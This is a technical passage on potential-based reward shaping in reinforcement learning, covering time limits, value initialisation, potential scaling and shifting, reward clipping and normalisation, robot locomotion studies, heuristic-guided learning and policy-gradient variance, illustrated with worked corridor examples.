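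*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), which studies navigation with a limited view, keeps the potential at the time limit and bounds the resulting error. Its episodes last at most 324 steps, so the error is at most γ³²⁴ times the largest potential, or about 4 percent of it at γ = 0.99 and 72 percent at γ = 0.999. Keeping the potential is therefore reasonable only if episodes are long relative to the discount horizon.

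Whether zeroing is correct also depends on how the algorithm treats the cut-off. If the time limit is part of the task, the last state is terminal, and both its value and its potential should be zero. If the limit is only a convenience of training, a value-based learner can carry the value estimate on, updating as though the episode continued. Its estimate for the next state is then V(s′) − Φ(s′), and the update aims at

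R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = R + γV(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the correct shaped value, and the terms cancel only if the designer keeps Φ(s′). Setting the potential to zero while still bootstrapping from the next state's value would make the target too low by γΦ(s′), and keeping the potential while setting the next value to zero would make it too high by the same amount. The designer therefore needs to keep both or set both to zero. A learner that uses only the summed rewards of each episode has no value estimate to bootstrap from, so it needs the final potential set to zero.

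### Potentials that rate actions

A potential over states can tell an agent that square 6 is better than square 5, but not directly that it should step right. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to potentials Φ(s, a) that rate actions in states. One of their two versions, look-ahead advice, uses the next action a′ as well:

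F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The sum telescopes as before, but what remains is −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. The learned values are therefore Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and their ranking can be wrong. To correct this, the agent must add the potential back and choose the action with the highest value of

learned Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a)

On square 5 of the corridor, the correct values are 0.656 for stepping right and 0.531 for stepping left. Suppose the designer advises stepping right by giving it a potential of 0.5 and stepping left a potential of 0. The learned values become 0.156 and 0.531, so an agent that acted on them directly would step left, against the advice. Adding the potentials back restores the correct values. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), policy invariance likewise depends on removing the potential's effect from the final Q-values.

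The other version, look-back advice, compares the current action with the previous one:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(previous s, previous a) / γ

Here the remaining term depends only on the previous state and action, which the agent can no longer change, so the agent does not need to correct for it when choosing an action. But the reward now depends on how the agent reached the state, and the standard model allows this only if the state records it.

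In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any reward function that depends only on the current transition into a time-varying potential over states and actions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports that Behboudian and colleagues later showed this conversion can change the optimal policy. Writing a reward in potential form therefore does not guarantee that the optimal policy is preserved if the agent chooses actions without the matching correction.

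### What the guarantee leaves out

Policy invariance does not guarantee faster learning. Parr notes that a badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration. For simple value learners, shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to changing the initial value estimates, so a misleading potential has the same effect as misleading initial estimates.

Potential-based shaping can fail to help because it leaves an algorithm's behaviour unchanged. Grześ shows this for R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and plans as if every unfamiliar state were highly valuable. R-max treats unfamiliar states as terminal when it plans, so if their potentials are all zero, shaping does not change its exploration, however informative the other potentials are. To guide R-max, the designer has to give promising unfamiliar states a higher potential.

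The guarantee also doesn't cover the policy an agent has when training stops. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives an example with lava that ends the episode. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled so that it is −1 at the start. Halfway to the goal, a step forward earns at most 0.12 in shaping reward, while stepping into the lava earns 0.5, because the potential jumps from −0.5 to 0. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent dies or succeeds, so they don't favour death. But an agent that has not yet learned what lies beyond the next step sees a larger immediate reward for dying.

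Finally, potential-based shaping does not correct mistakes in R, because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. If circling in the lagoon is the best way to raise the CoastRunners score, it remains the best way after the designer adds any potential-based F. Early in training, a potential that rises along the course might lead the agent to finish races, but a sufficiently capable learner would still go back to circling in the lagoon.

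## Initial estimates, scale and offset in value learning

A potential can speed up or slow down learning in an agent that keeps value estimates, depending heavily on how the shaping rewards compare with the agent's initial estimates.

### Shaping as a change of starting estimates

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two tabular Q-learning agents. The first learns from R + F, with F built from a fixed potential Φ. The second learns from R alone, but each of its initial Q-values is higher than the first agent's by Φ(s). The paper proves that if both agents go through the same experiences, every update changes both tables by the same amount.

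Take the corridor with γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and a potential equal to the square number divided by 10. The shaped agent starts with every estimate at 0. The unshaped agent starts with 0.5 for both actions on square 5 and 0.6 for both on square 6. Each steps from square 5 to square 6, which has no task reward and a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04:

with shaping: 0 + 0.5 [0.04 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 0.02

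without shaping: 0.5 + 0.5 [0 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5] = 0.52

Both estimates rise by 0.02, and the gap between them is still 0.5, the potential of square 5. To see that this always happens, put Q + Φ in place of Q in the unshaped agent's update. The bracket becomes

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = r + F + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

which is the shaped agent's bracket. If the tables differ by Φ(s) before an update, they therefore differ by Φ(s) after it.

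The agents also behave alike if they choose actions using only the differences between the Q-values in a state. Rules that do this include picking the highest value, with or without occasional random moves, and softmax, which favours higher values by an amount that depends on the differences. If the agents instead picked actions in proportion to their Q-values, they could behave differently. After the update above, the shaped agent, with estimates of 0.02 and 0, would step right every time, while the unshaped agent, with estimates of 0.52 and 0.5, would do so only 51 percent of the time. The proof also assumes that both agents use the same step size and that the potential stays fixed. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and to methods that pass credit back over several steps.

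With a table, a designer can therefore skip the shaping rewards and write the potential into the initial estimates. This is harder with a neural network because its initial outputs come from random weights. Training a network on R + F is the same as training it on R with Φ(s) permanently added to its output, since the errors are equal and Φ has no trainable weights.

The equivalence also means that the known effects of good and bad initial values apply to potentials. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that if initial values are too low, an agent may take time exponential in the size of the task to find the goal. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the agent takes only polynomial time, because each action it tries turns out worse than estimated and it moves on to untried ones.

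### When a first update raises an action's value

Suppose every estimate starts at the same value Q₀. The first time the agent takes an action that does not end the episode, the update is

new Q = Q₀ + α [R + F − (1 − γ)Q₀]

The estimate rises if R + F is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls if it is smaller. Müller and Kudenko base their theory of effective shaping on this comparison. They want a step to a higher potential to raise the estimate, so that the agent repeats the step, and a step to a lower potential to reduce the estimate.

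On square 5 of the corridor, a step right has a shaping reward of 0.04 and a step left has −0.14. The starting value decides what the agent makes of them:

| Initial Q | (1 − γ) × initial Q | After stepping right | After stepping left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| −2 | −0.2 | −1.88 | −1.97 |

If the initial estimates are 0, the agent repeats a step right and avoids a step left, as the designer intended. If they are 1, trying either action lowers its estimate, so an agent that has just made the correct move prefers the one it hasn't tried. If they are −2, trying either action raises its estimate, so the agent keeps repeating whichever it tried first until it tries the other at random.

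### An ideal potential that fails

Müller and Kudenko demonstrate the problem on a 25 by 25 grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners and a reward of 1 at the goal. They use the optimal value of each state as its potential, which is the best guidance a potential over states can give. With this potential, R + F is 0 for every optimal action and negative for every other action.

Agents whose Q-values started at −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 training steps. An agent whose Q-values started at 0 quickly found short routes, but its performance took much longer to settle. With this starting value, the estimate for an optimal action stays at 0, so the agent cannot distinguish it from an action it has never tried.

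The best curve in the experiment comes from an initial value printed as 0.01, which is probably missing a minus sign. Müller and Kudenko argue for a value slightly below zero and describe this one as pessimistic about the optimal actions. Starting from +0.01, an optimal action would lose value on its first update and fall behind the untried actions, whereas from −0.01 it would gain value and move ahead of them. If so, the experiment shows the advantage of starting just below the value of the best action.

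The update rule also explains why the other two starts did so badly. If γ was 0.95 and the step size 0.1, as in the paper's other grid experiments, then when all estimates start at −1, an action's estimate rises if R + F is above −0.05. Near the start of the grid, where the optimal values are only about 0.09, even a step away from the goal has a shaped reward of about −0.01, so the agent learns to repeat it. When the estimates start at 1, they have to fall to zero or below, but an update for an optimal action reduces its estimate by only 0.5 percent while neighbouring estimates are all about equal. The grid has about 2,500 pairs of states and actions, so each would get about 40 updates in 100,000 steps, leaving such an estimate at about 0.82.

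Slightly pessimistic initial estimates work here because the potential already guides the agent toward the goal from every square. With a poor potential, the same estimates would make the agent settle on the first action that looked acceptable, so optimistic ones would be safer.

### Shifting the potential by a constant

Since only the sum of the initial Q-value and the potential matters, a designer can correct a bad start by shifting the potential. Müller and Kudenko add the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state. On a step between two such states, the constant changes the shaping reward by

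γ × b/(γ − 1) − b/(γ − 1) = b

so every ordinary step earns b more than before. They choose b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − R, where R is the reward for an ordinary step, because this cancels both the starting value and the step reward from the comparison.

They tested this on a grid with γ = 0.95, starting values of −1, 0 and 1, and 250,000 training steps. When only the goal had a reward, the agent converged from each starting value only with the matching b. Wiewiora's result explains why. When ordinary steps have no reward, the matching b is −Q₀, which cancels the starting value, so the three successful agents were all equivalent to one that started from 0.

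The constant does not cancel on the last step of an episode, because the terminal state must keep a potential of zero, so that step earns an extra b/(1 − γ) instead of b. The totals still balance over a whole episode, but the agent receives this large reward or penalty long before its estimates reflect the balance. In a second version of the grid, every step had a reward of −1, so the matching b for initial estimates of 0 was 1, and the last step earned an extra 20. Episodes also ended after 250 steps, and the agent then received the extra 20 on whatever square it occupied. Some runs converged very quickly, while others got stuck returning to a square where an earlier episode had reached the step limit.

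Müller and Kudenko repeated the test with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and each step has a reward of −1, b = 1 gave the best policies, as the theory predicts. The agent solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced, performance was close to zero for any b above zero. The last step probably explains this too, because at γ = 0.99, b = 1 adds 100 to the step on which the pole falls.

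Adding b directly to every reward is simpler, but it is equivalent only in tasks that never end. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves that, in such tasks, adding (1 − γ)c to every reward raises every value by c and leaves the differences between actions unchanged. Sun, Han and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022). A network's estimates start near zero, so subtracting a constant from all rewards puts the correct values below the estimates and makes the agent optimistic. In a maze with a reward only at the goal, the agent learned faster this way than with a standard bonus for rarely visited states. Adding a constant makes the agent pessimistic, which Sun and colleagues recommend for learning from a fixed set of recorded data, where the agent cannot test optimistic estimates.

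Müller and Kudenko object that this work leaves out the condition on terminal states. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) avoids the problem by assuming a task without terminal states.

### Small steps forward that earn a penalty

A step that raises the potential by δ has a shaping reward of γ(Φ(s) + δ) − Φ(s). This is negative whenever

δ < (1 − γ)Φ(s) / γ

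Suppose a designer measures progress as a percentage, uses it as the potential, and sets γ to 0.99. At a potential of 50, the agent must gain more than about 0.505 in one step to receive a positive reward. Moving from 50 to 50.4 gives a reward of −0.104. Negative potentials reverse the error, so moving from −50 to −50.4 gives a reward of 0.104 even though it is a step in the wrong direction. An agent whose estimates start at zero will at first avoid the small improvement or repeat the small setback.

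This matters most in tasks with many short steps. A robot controller that acts 100 times a second makes little progress per action, but the loss from discounting is the same however short the step is. In Müller and Kudenko's grid, the start is 48 moves from the goal, so a potential that rose evenly from 0 to 1 would gain about 0.021 per move. At γ = 0.95, it would start to penalise correct moves about 40 percent of the way to the goal.

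The proposed remedy is a potential that grows exponentially, such as 32 raised to the power of the progress made. The gain in progress needed for a positive reward then no longer depends on the current state. With a base of 32 and γ = 0.95, the required gain is about 0.015, which every correct move in the grid exceeds.

An agent can also earn a shaping reward for standing still, equal to (γ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive when the potential is negative. This may be one reason agents dawdle, but the results in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* show that it cannot be the whole cause. The paper trained an agent with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. The agent saw only the 5 by 5 squares around it and had to find the opening in a wall. The potential was minus the length of the shortest path to the goal. In 3 of 10 runs the agent never learned and went round in loops. Adding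 a constant turned the reward for standing still into a small penalty, but 2 of 10 runs still failed, while none failed without shaping.

### How large the potential should be

Multiplying a potential by a large constant can make the goal look bad early in training. Suppose the potential in the corridor is the square number, without dividing by 10. Stepping from square 9 into the goal then gives a reward of 1 − 9 = −8, while stepping back to square 8 gives only −1.8. The correct values are −8 for finishing and −8.19 for stepping back, so finishing is still better by 0.19. An agent whose value estimates start at 0 learns this only after it has learned how low the long-run value of stepping back is.

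Müller and Kudenko therefore advise keeping the potential below the goal reward, so that the last step has a positive total. Their exact limit is the goal reward minus (1 − γ)Q₀. It should be the goal reward minus Q₀, because a terminal state has a value of zero, but the two limits are the same if the estimates start at 0. The limit leaves little room to correct a bad starting value by changing the scale, so they shift the potential instead.

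Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, apply this limit to a learned potential for simulated robot arms. A model that reads images and text compares pairs of camera images and picks the one closer to the goal. A second network learns a score from these choices. The score is unbounded, so they map it to the range from 0 to 0.9, just under the goal reward of 1. *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model* (2026) leaves a wider margin. A simulated infant learning to roll over earns 100 times the change in its progress, and 500 once progress reaches 0.95.

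### Clipping and normalisation

Training code often alters rewards before the agent learns from them, which can undo a careful choice of scale. Clipping replaces any reward outside a fixed range, often −1 to 1, with the nearest limit. With that range, a goal reward of 10 and a shaping reward of 2 both become 1, so the agent can't learn from them that the goal matters more. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) says that earlier work on normalisation had not discussed how clipping affects behaviour.

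Clipping can also bring back the loops that potential-based shaping removes. Suppose an agent climbs a slope in three steps, each raising the potential by 1, and then falls back to the bottom in a single step. Without discounting, the shaping rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −3, which add up to zero. Clipping changes the −3 to −1, so every lap gives a total reward of 2.

A less drastic fix is to cap a single term before adding it to the others. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, trained simulated machines to reach a position and stay there, with a penalty on squared speed. With a penalty weight of 1, a two-link pendulum stayed balanced for 0.018 seconds. Capping squared speed at 4 raised this to 5.72 seconds, close to the 6.87 seconds reached with no speed penalty. The cap helped because, without it, rare moments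 of very high speed produced return targets as low as about −3 million, and the value network used its capacity to fit them. These figures come from one seed, but runs with five seeds showed the same recovery.

Normalisation usually divides rewards by a running estimate of how much returns vary. Dividing R + F as a whole keeps the ratio of R to F the same, but adding F can still shrink the task reward. In the corridor with a 20-step limit, one random episode in 26 succeeds, so undiscounted returns have a standard deviation of about 0.19. Dividing by it turns the goal reward of 1 into 5.2. If shaping raises the standard deviation to 2, the goal reward becomes 0.5 instead. An experiment that compares training with and without F then also changes the size of the task reward.

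Normalising R and F separately discards the designer's weighting. For example, shaping rewards of about 0.01 and task rewards of about 1 would end up roughly the same size. Subtracting the average reward adds a constant to the reward at every step, which has the effects on terminal states described above. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that normalised returns stay the same when all rewards are scaled and shifted together, but the proof adds the same total shift to every return, which is wrong if episodes differ in length.

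The divisor also changes during training. An agent may gain a potential of 0.6 when the divisor is 2 and lose it when the divisor is 3, so the scaled amounts, 0.3 and 0.2, no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma therefore treats reward normalisation as one of the practical conditions on which the guarantees depend.

But leaving rewards unscaled is often worse. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), dividing rewards by the standard deviation of returns more than doubled PPO's average reward on three simulated walking tasks. The benefit depends on the task and the method. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) found that normalising the value estimates was crucial to performance with two simulated bodies but significantly harmed it with a third. *RLeXplore* (2024), a study of added rewards for exploring, found that agents failed to explore with almost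 all of these rewards unless the code normalised them. In one of its games, mapping the rewards to a fixed range worked more reliably than the usual division by a running standard deviation. Effects of this size could easily hide or imitate the effect of a shaping reward.

### Potential-based and direct rewards on robots

Most early evidence for potential-based shaping came from grids and other small problems. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested it on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run with PPO. Their baseline reward encouraged the robot to follow commanded speeds and turns, and penalised strain and jerky movement. They added three common terms to this baseline, for an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned legs. In the direct version, the robot earned each term at every step according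 to its current posture. In the potential-based version, it earned only the change in each term from one step to the next.

Over ten runs of each version, with all policies judged on the baseline reward, the potential-based version learned slightly faster and finished with a slightly higher reward. Its results varied much less between runs, with a variance of 0.946 against 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 for the baseline alone. Robots trained on the baseline alone ran with their legs turned inward, and both kinds of shaping corrected this.

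The two versions differed most clearly when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Potential-based terms gave similar results across this range. Direct terms with large weights made the robot satisfy them at the expense of running, especially the term for an upright body, since a running body leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, the direct version kept the robot's average height at 0.596 metres, close to the 0.6 target, while the potential-based version let it rise to 0.639.

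This robustness comes partly from how little the potential-based term can add to the return. By the paper's formulas, a height term with a weight of 1 and γ = 0.99 can add up to 100 in direct form, because the robot earns it again at every step, but at most 1 in potential-based form. The same tenfold increase in weight can therefore distort the return far more in the direct form. The small potential-based total may also explain the small gain in speed.

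The tested version also lacked the theoretical guarantee. Jeon and colleagues found that discounting the potential made training unstable, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) in the shaping reward and kept γ = 0.99 elsewhere. A plausible reason for the instability is that discounting penalizes small improvements. At 100 actions a second, a robot near the ideal posture would have to improve its score by about 1 percent with each action to avoid a negative shaping reward.

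Direct terms remained the norm in later work. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) says engineers define and weight each term by hand, and cites Jeon and colleagues for an alternative that makes this easier. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) instead uses fewer terms. It reports that humanoid rewards often have 20 or more, but that fewer than ten were enough to train walking policies that transferred to real robots.

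Zhang and colleagues' experiments confirm how sensitive direct terms are to their weight. Across seven simulated tasks, agents trained without a speed penalty reached the target and slowed down there in 87 to 100 percent of attempts. The largest penalty weight reduced the time a humanoid stayed within the target limits from 6.74 seconds to 0.089. A small penalty helped a robot arm whose reward specified only the position and angle of its hand. Without it, the arm kept moving its other joints after the hand had arrived, and a weight of 0.001 stopped this. Zhang and colleagues did not test a potential-based version of the penalty.

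Potential-based shaping has since spread to robot arms, where the potential often comes from camera images. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) adds a shaping term to a simple success reward in eight simulated tasks, using a reward model's score as the potential. *Beyond Pixels* (2026), which deals with real robot arms, reports that plain potential-based shaping can destabilize training when the learned potential doesn't distinguish partial successes from failures. Its method adds a second potential that rises each time the robot passes a milestone.

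## Shorter horizons and policy gradients

Shaping can also speed up learning by giving feedback sooner after the action that led to it. How much this helps depends on how far ahead the agent's algorithm looks.

### The reward horizon

*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) introduced the reward horizon, which is the number of decisions an agent must make before its rewards reliably show which first action was best. A task has a reward horizon of H if, in every state the optimal policy visits, the best plan for the next H steps starts with the action that is best for the whole task. The returns of that plan and its closest alternative must also differ enough, relative to their random variation, for the agent to tell them apart in a reasonable number of attempts.

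With a reward only at the goal, the corridor has a reward horizon of 10, because all plans of fewer than 10 moves from square 0 earn the same reward. Ten moves with two choices each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans to compare. If the potential is each square's number divided by 10, then on every square a step right earns a higher immediate reward than a step left, so the horizon falls to 1 and the agent has only two plans to compare.

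Laud and DeJong built an algorithm around this idea. In each unfamiliar state, it tries every plan of length H equally often and then fixes the first action of the best one. They proved that the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with H and depends on the size of the critical region, the set of states the optimal policy visits, rather than on the total number of states. For example, if the best route through a 1,000-room building passes through 10 rooms, the critical region contains only those 10.

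They also tested ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They delayed a successful shaping reward by collecting it over 1, 5 or 15 actions and giving the agent the average at the end. The walker first averaged 11 metres after 1,400 episodes with a shaping reward on every action, 2,700 with one on every fifth, 4,500 with one on every fifteenth and 7,000 with none. This slowdown is far milder than the exponential bound allows. Because the agent received an average rather than a sum, longer delays also reduced the total shaping reward, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also found that longer delays slowed learning in a grid world with random moves.

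### When looking one step ahead is enough

If the potential is the optimal value V*, the reward horizon is always 1. The expected reward for an action is then

E[ R + γV*(s′) − V*(s) ] = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The shaped reward is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. On square 5 of the corridor, stepping right has a shaped reward of 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.656 = 0, and stepping left has 0.9 × 0.590 − 0.656 = −0.125. An agent that picks the action with the highest immediate shaped reward therefore behaves optimally without any planning.

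An exact count of the remaining steps gives a slightly different potential from the discounted value. If every step has a reward of −1 and γ is 0.9, a state ten steps from the goal has a value of −6.51, not −10. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021), which takes its potentials from the distance estimates of planning programs, notes that the agent must still learn this difference even if the distances are perfect. It therefore discounts the distances before using them.

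Even a perfect potential may not help an ordinary algorithm, because the algorithm still estimates long-run returns with the original discount factor when looking one step ahead would be enough. This is why Müller and Kudenko's Q-learning agents could fail with the optimal value as their potential when their initial estimates were wrong.

### A potential with a smaller discount factor

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, make the algorithm look less far ahead. Their method starts from a heuristic h(s), which is a guess of the optimal value, and a number λ between 0 and 1. The agent trains with

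reward: R + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

discount factor: λγ

The heuristic replaces the future rewards that the smaller discount factor removes. At λ = 1 the task is unchanged, and at λ = 0 the agent considers only the next reward and the heuristic value of the next state. The method has the same optimal policies as adding the shaping reward γh(s′) − h(s) and training with the discount factor λγ instead of γ.

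That mismatch between the two discount factors shortens the horizon, but it also removes the guarantee of policy invariance. Suppose h is the correct value on every square of the corridor except square 5, where it is 1 instead of 0.656. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, walking from square 5 to the goal has a value of 0.656 in the new task, but stepping back and forth between squares 5 and 6 has a value of 0.665. The optimal policy therefore never reaches the goal, and more training does not help. Raising λ to 0.6 lowers the value of the loop to 0.645, which makes walking to the goal optimal again. The same faulty h would leave the optimal policy unchanged if it were used as a potential with the original discount factor.

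Cheng and colleagues prove that a policy's shortfall on the original task is the sum of two terms. One, the regret, measures how far the policy is from optimal in the shortened task, and more training can reduce it. The other, the bias, comes from solving the shortened task instead of the original. If h is within ε of V* everywhere, their proof limits the bias to

2(1 − λ)γε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the limit is 198ε at λ = 0, 9.9ε at λ = 0.95 and zero at λ = 1. The bound printed in the paper is looser and does not reach zero at λ = 1. Because the limit falls as λ rises, the paper proposes starting with a low λ and raising it during training.

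The direction of the error in h matters as well as its size. A heuristic does less damage if no state's estimate exceeds what the agent could obtain by taking the best next step and then receiving the heuristic value. The false value on square 5 breaks this rule. The value of any real policy satisfies it but can still undervalue the states on the best route. In a ten-state example with λ = 0.5, the values of a short-sighted policy led the agent away from the optimal route, while those of a random policy led it the right way. The random policy earned less from the starting state, but its values rose and fell in the same places as V*.

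Cheng and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, with 30 seeds each. Their base algorithm was SAC, which uses learned Q-values to train a policy. In a reaching task with a reward only at the goal, SAC performed poorly both alone and with potential-based shaping, while the heuristic-guided version learned quickly. For the other four tasks, they trained a network to learn the heuristic from the returns of 50 policies saved during an earlier SAC run. The gain was small in one of these tasks and may have come with a worse final policy in another. Lowering the discount factor without a heuristic did not help.

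On a hopping robot, constant values of λ above 0.98 worked worse than 0.95. The robot's γ was 0.999, so λ = 0.95 shortened the effective horizon from 1,000 steps to about 20.

These results somewhat overstate the method's advantage. The training curves omit the experience used to learn the heuristics. The potential-based agents also used settings tuned for SAC on the original reward, and SAC is sensitive to reward scale. In three of the five tasks, the best settings kept λ almost constant below 1, so the agent never returned to the original objective and the guarantee for rising λ did not apply. In a further test with PPO on 16 video games, the method helped on half and made little difference on most of the others.

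*Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) uses the equivalent form, with the original γ in the potential and a smaller discount factor in training. It gradually raises the smaller factor so that the agent still ends with the optimal policy.

### What a potential does to a full return

A policy-gradient method changes the weights of the policy in the direction

E[ Σ ∇log π(a | s) × G ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and G is the return from that step onwards. The factor ∇log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that makes the action more probable.

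Over a full episode, potential-based shaping telescopes and turns G into G − Φ(s). The expected effect of the extra term in state s is

−Φ(s) × Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = −Φ(s) × ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = −Φ(s) × ∇1 = 0

The first step uses π∇log π = ∇π, and the second uses the fact that the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. The potential shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so its contributions to the gradient cancel on average. The expected gradient is therefore the same for any potential, good or bad. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses this identity to show that two rewards for a language model produce the same expected gradient because they differ only by a potential.

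A potential can still change the variance of the updates. Suppose a policy picks left or right with equal probability, right earns 1, left earns 0, and the episode then ends. With a single weight that favours right, the update is 0.5 × (G − Φ) after going right and −0.5 × (G − Φ) after going left:

| Potential | Update after right | Update after left | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
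| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |

A potential close to the average return reduces the noise, and one more than twice the average return increases it. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) derives this condition and points out that the optimal value can exceed that threshold early in training. In the corridor, V* on square 0 is 0.387, but an agent that moves at random with a limit of 20 steps has an average return of less than 0.015.

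Most policy-gradient code subtracts a baseline from the return, usually a value estimate from a second network called the critic. A critic trained on R + F learns V − Φ, so the update uses (G − Φ) − (V − Φ) = G − V. Once the critic is accurate, the potential therefore does not change the variance of the update.

### Shortened returns and advantage estimation

The cancellation depends on adding up rewards until the episode ends. If the algorithm stops adding them after k steps, the leftover term γᵏΦ(sₖ) depends on the actions and remains in the expected gradient.

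Algorithms usually add the critic's discounted estimate for the state where they stop summing rewards. An accurate estimate cancels the leftover potential, as it does at a time limit. An untrained critic's estimate is roughly zero, so the potential remains and actions that lead to a higher potential get more credit. As with tabular Q-learning, the agent learns as though its initial value estimates had been higher by Φ.

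Many programs, including most versions of PPO, combine sums of different lengths through generalized advantage estimation. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define the estimated advantage of an action as

δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …, where δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

Each δ is a shaped reward with the critic's V as its potential, and γλ is a smaller discount factor. The method therefore works much like heuristic-guided learning, using a value estimate that the agent learns itself. If V is exactly the value of the current policy, the first δ captures an action's whole effect on expected reward. Later terms add only noise, and the smaller discount factor removes much of it. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 17.

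Lowering λ below 1 again introduces bias when V is wrong. At λ = 1, the sum telescopes to the full return minus V(s), so errors in V do not affect the expected gradient. At λ = 0, the estimate relies on V for everything after the next reward. Schulman and colleagues got the best results at intermediate λ, from 0.92 to 0.99 for balancing a pole and from 0.96 to 0.99 for a simulated two-legged runner. For standing up from the floor, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 worked about equally well.

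### Ruling out parts of the environment

An estimate of the optimal value can also tell an agent which areas it need not explore. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, give one of the few proofs that such an estimate reduces the experience an agent needs. Their shaping term Ṽ must satisfy

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state s

The factor β is at least 1 and measures how far Ṽ might fall below the true value, so the true value of any state is at most βṼ.

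The method, UCBVI-Shaped, modifies UCBVI, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and plans with a bonus for rarely tried actions. It scales the bonus by Ṽ and caps every value estimate at βṼ, rather than adding Ṽ to the reward. If an action looks worse than the best alternative even under its cap, the agent soon stops trying it, and stops visiting any state it can reach only through such actions.

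If the estimate for square 4 of the corridor is exact, stepping left from square 5 can return at most 0.9 × 0.590β = 0.531β. The best action returns 0.656, so the agent can rule out stepping left only if β is below about 1.23. With a larger β, it has to learn from experience that the step is a mistake.

The theorem bounds the regret, which here means the total shortfall over T episodes. Apart from logarithmic factors, the main term is proportional to

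H × β × (largest Ṽ) × √(remaining states × actions × T)

H is the length of an episode, and the remaining states are those that Ṽ does not rule out. Removing three quarters of the states therefore halves this term. A second term, which accounts for ruling states out, grows only logarithmically with T but becomes large when good and bad actions differ very little.

Gupta and colleagues tested the algorithm in three small mazes, using the true optimal value multiplied by random factors as Ṽ. Capping the estimates generally helped more than scaling the bonus, and the two together worked best. The gain was largest when the agent started in the middle of a corridor with the goal on one side, because Ṽ ruled out the other side. It was much smaller in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. Setting β to 1.2 or 1.5 gave similar results, while very large values slowed learning.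 The algorithm could also choose β during training, though less well when Ṽ was poor.

These experiments start from an answer that a designer would not have. The theorem also does not cover the usual practice of adding F to the reward. The gain comes from using Ṽ as a limit. UCBVI plans to the end of each episode in its learned model, so adding Ṽ as a potential would leave the best plan in that model unchanged, apart from any effect of the algorithm's own cap on values.

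### Features that learn at different speeds

A potential changes what the critic has to learn, and some values are easier to learn than others. *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (Bordelon, Masset et al., 2023) analyses a critic that learns under a fixed policy and computes V(s) as a weighted sum of fixed features, such as signals that respond to particular places in a room. The critic quickly learns patterns of value along which the features vary strongly, and learns other patterns slowly.

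Suppose each update removes 10 percent of the error in a fast pattern and 0.1 percent in a slow one. Reducing the error to 1 percent of its starting size takes about 44 updates for the fast pattern and about 4,600 for the slow one. A potential equal to half the true value halves both starting errors, but the slow one still shrinks by only 0.1 percent per update. A potential equal to just the slow part of the true value removes the slow error from the start, so only the fast error remains to be learned.

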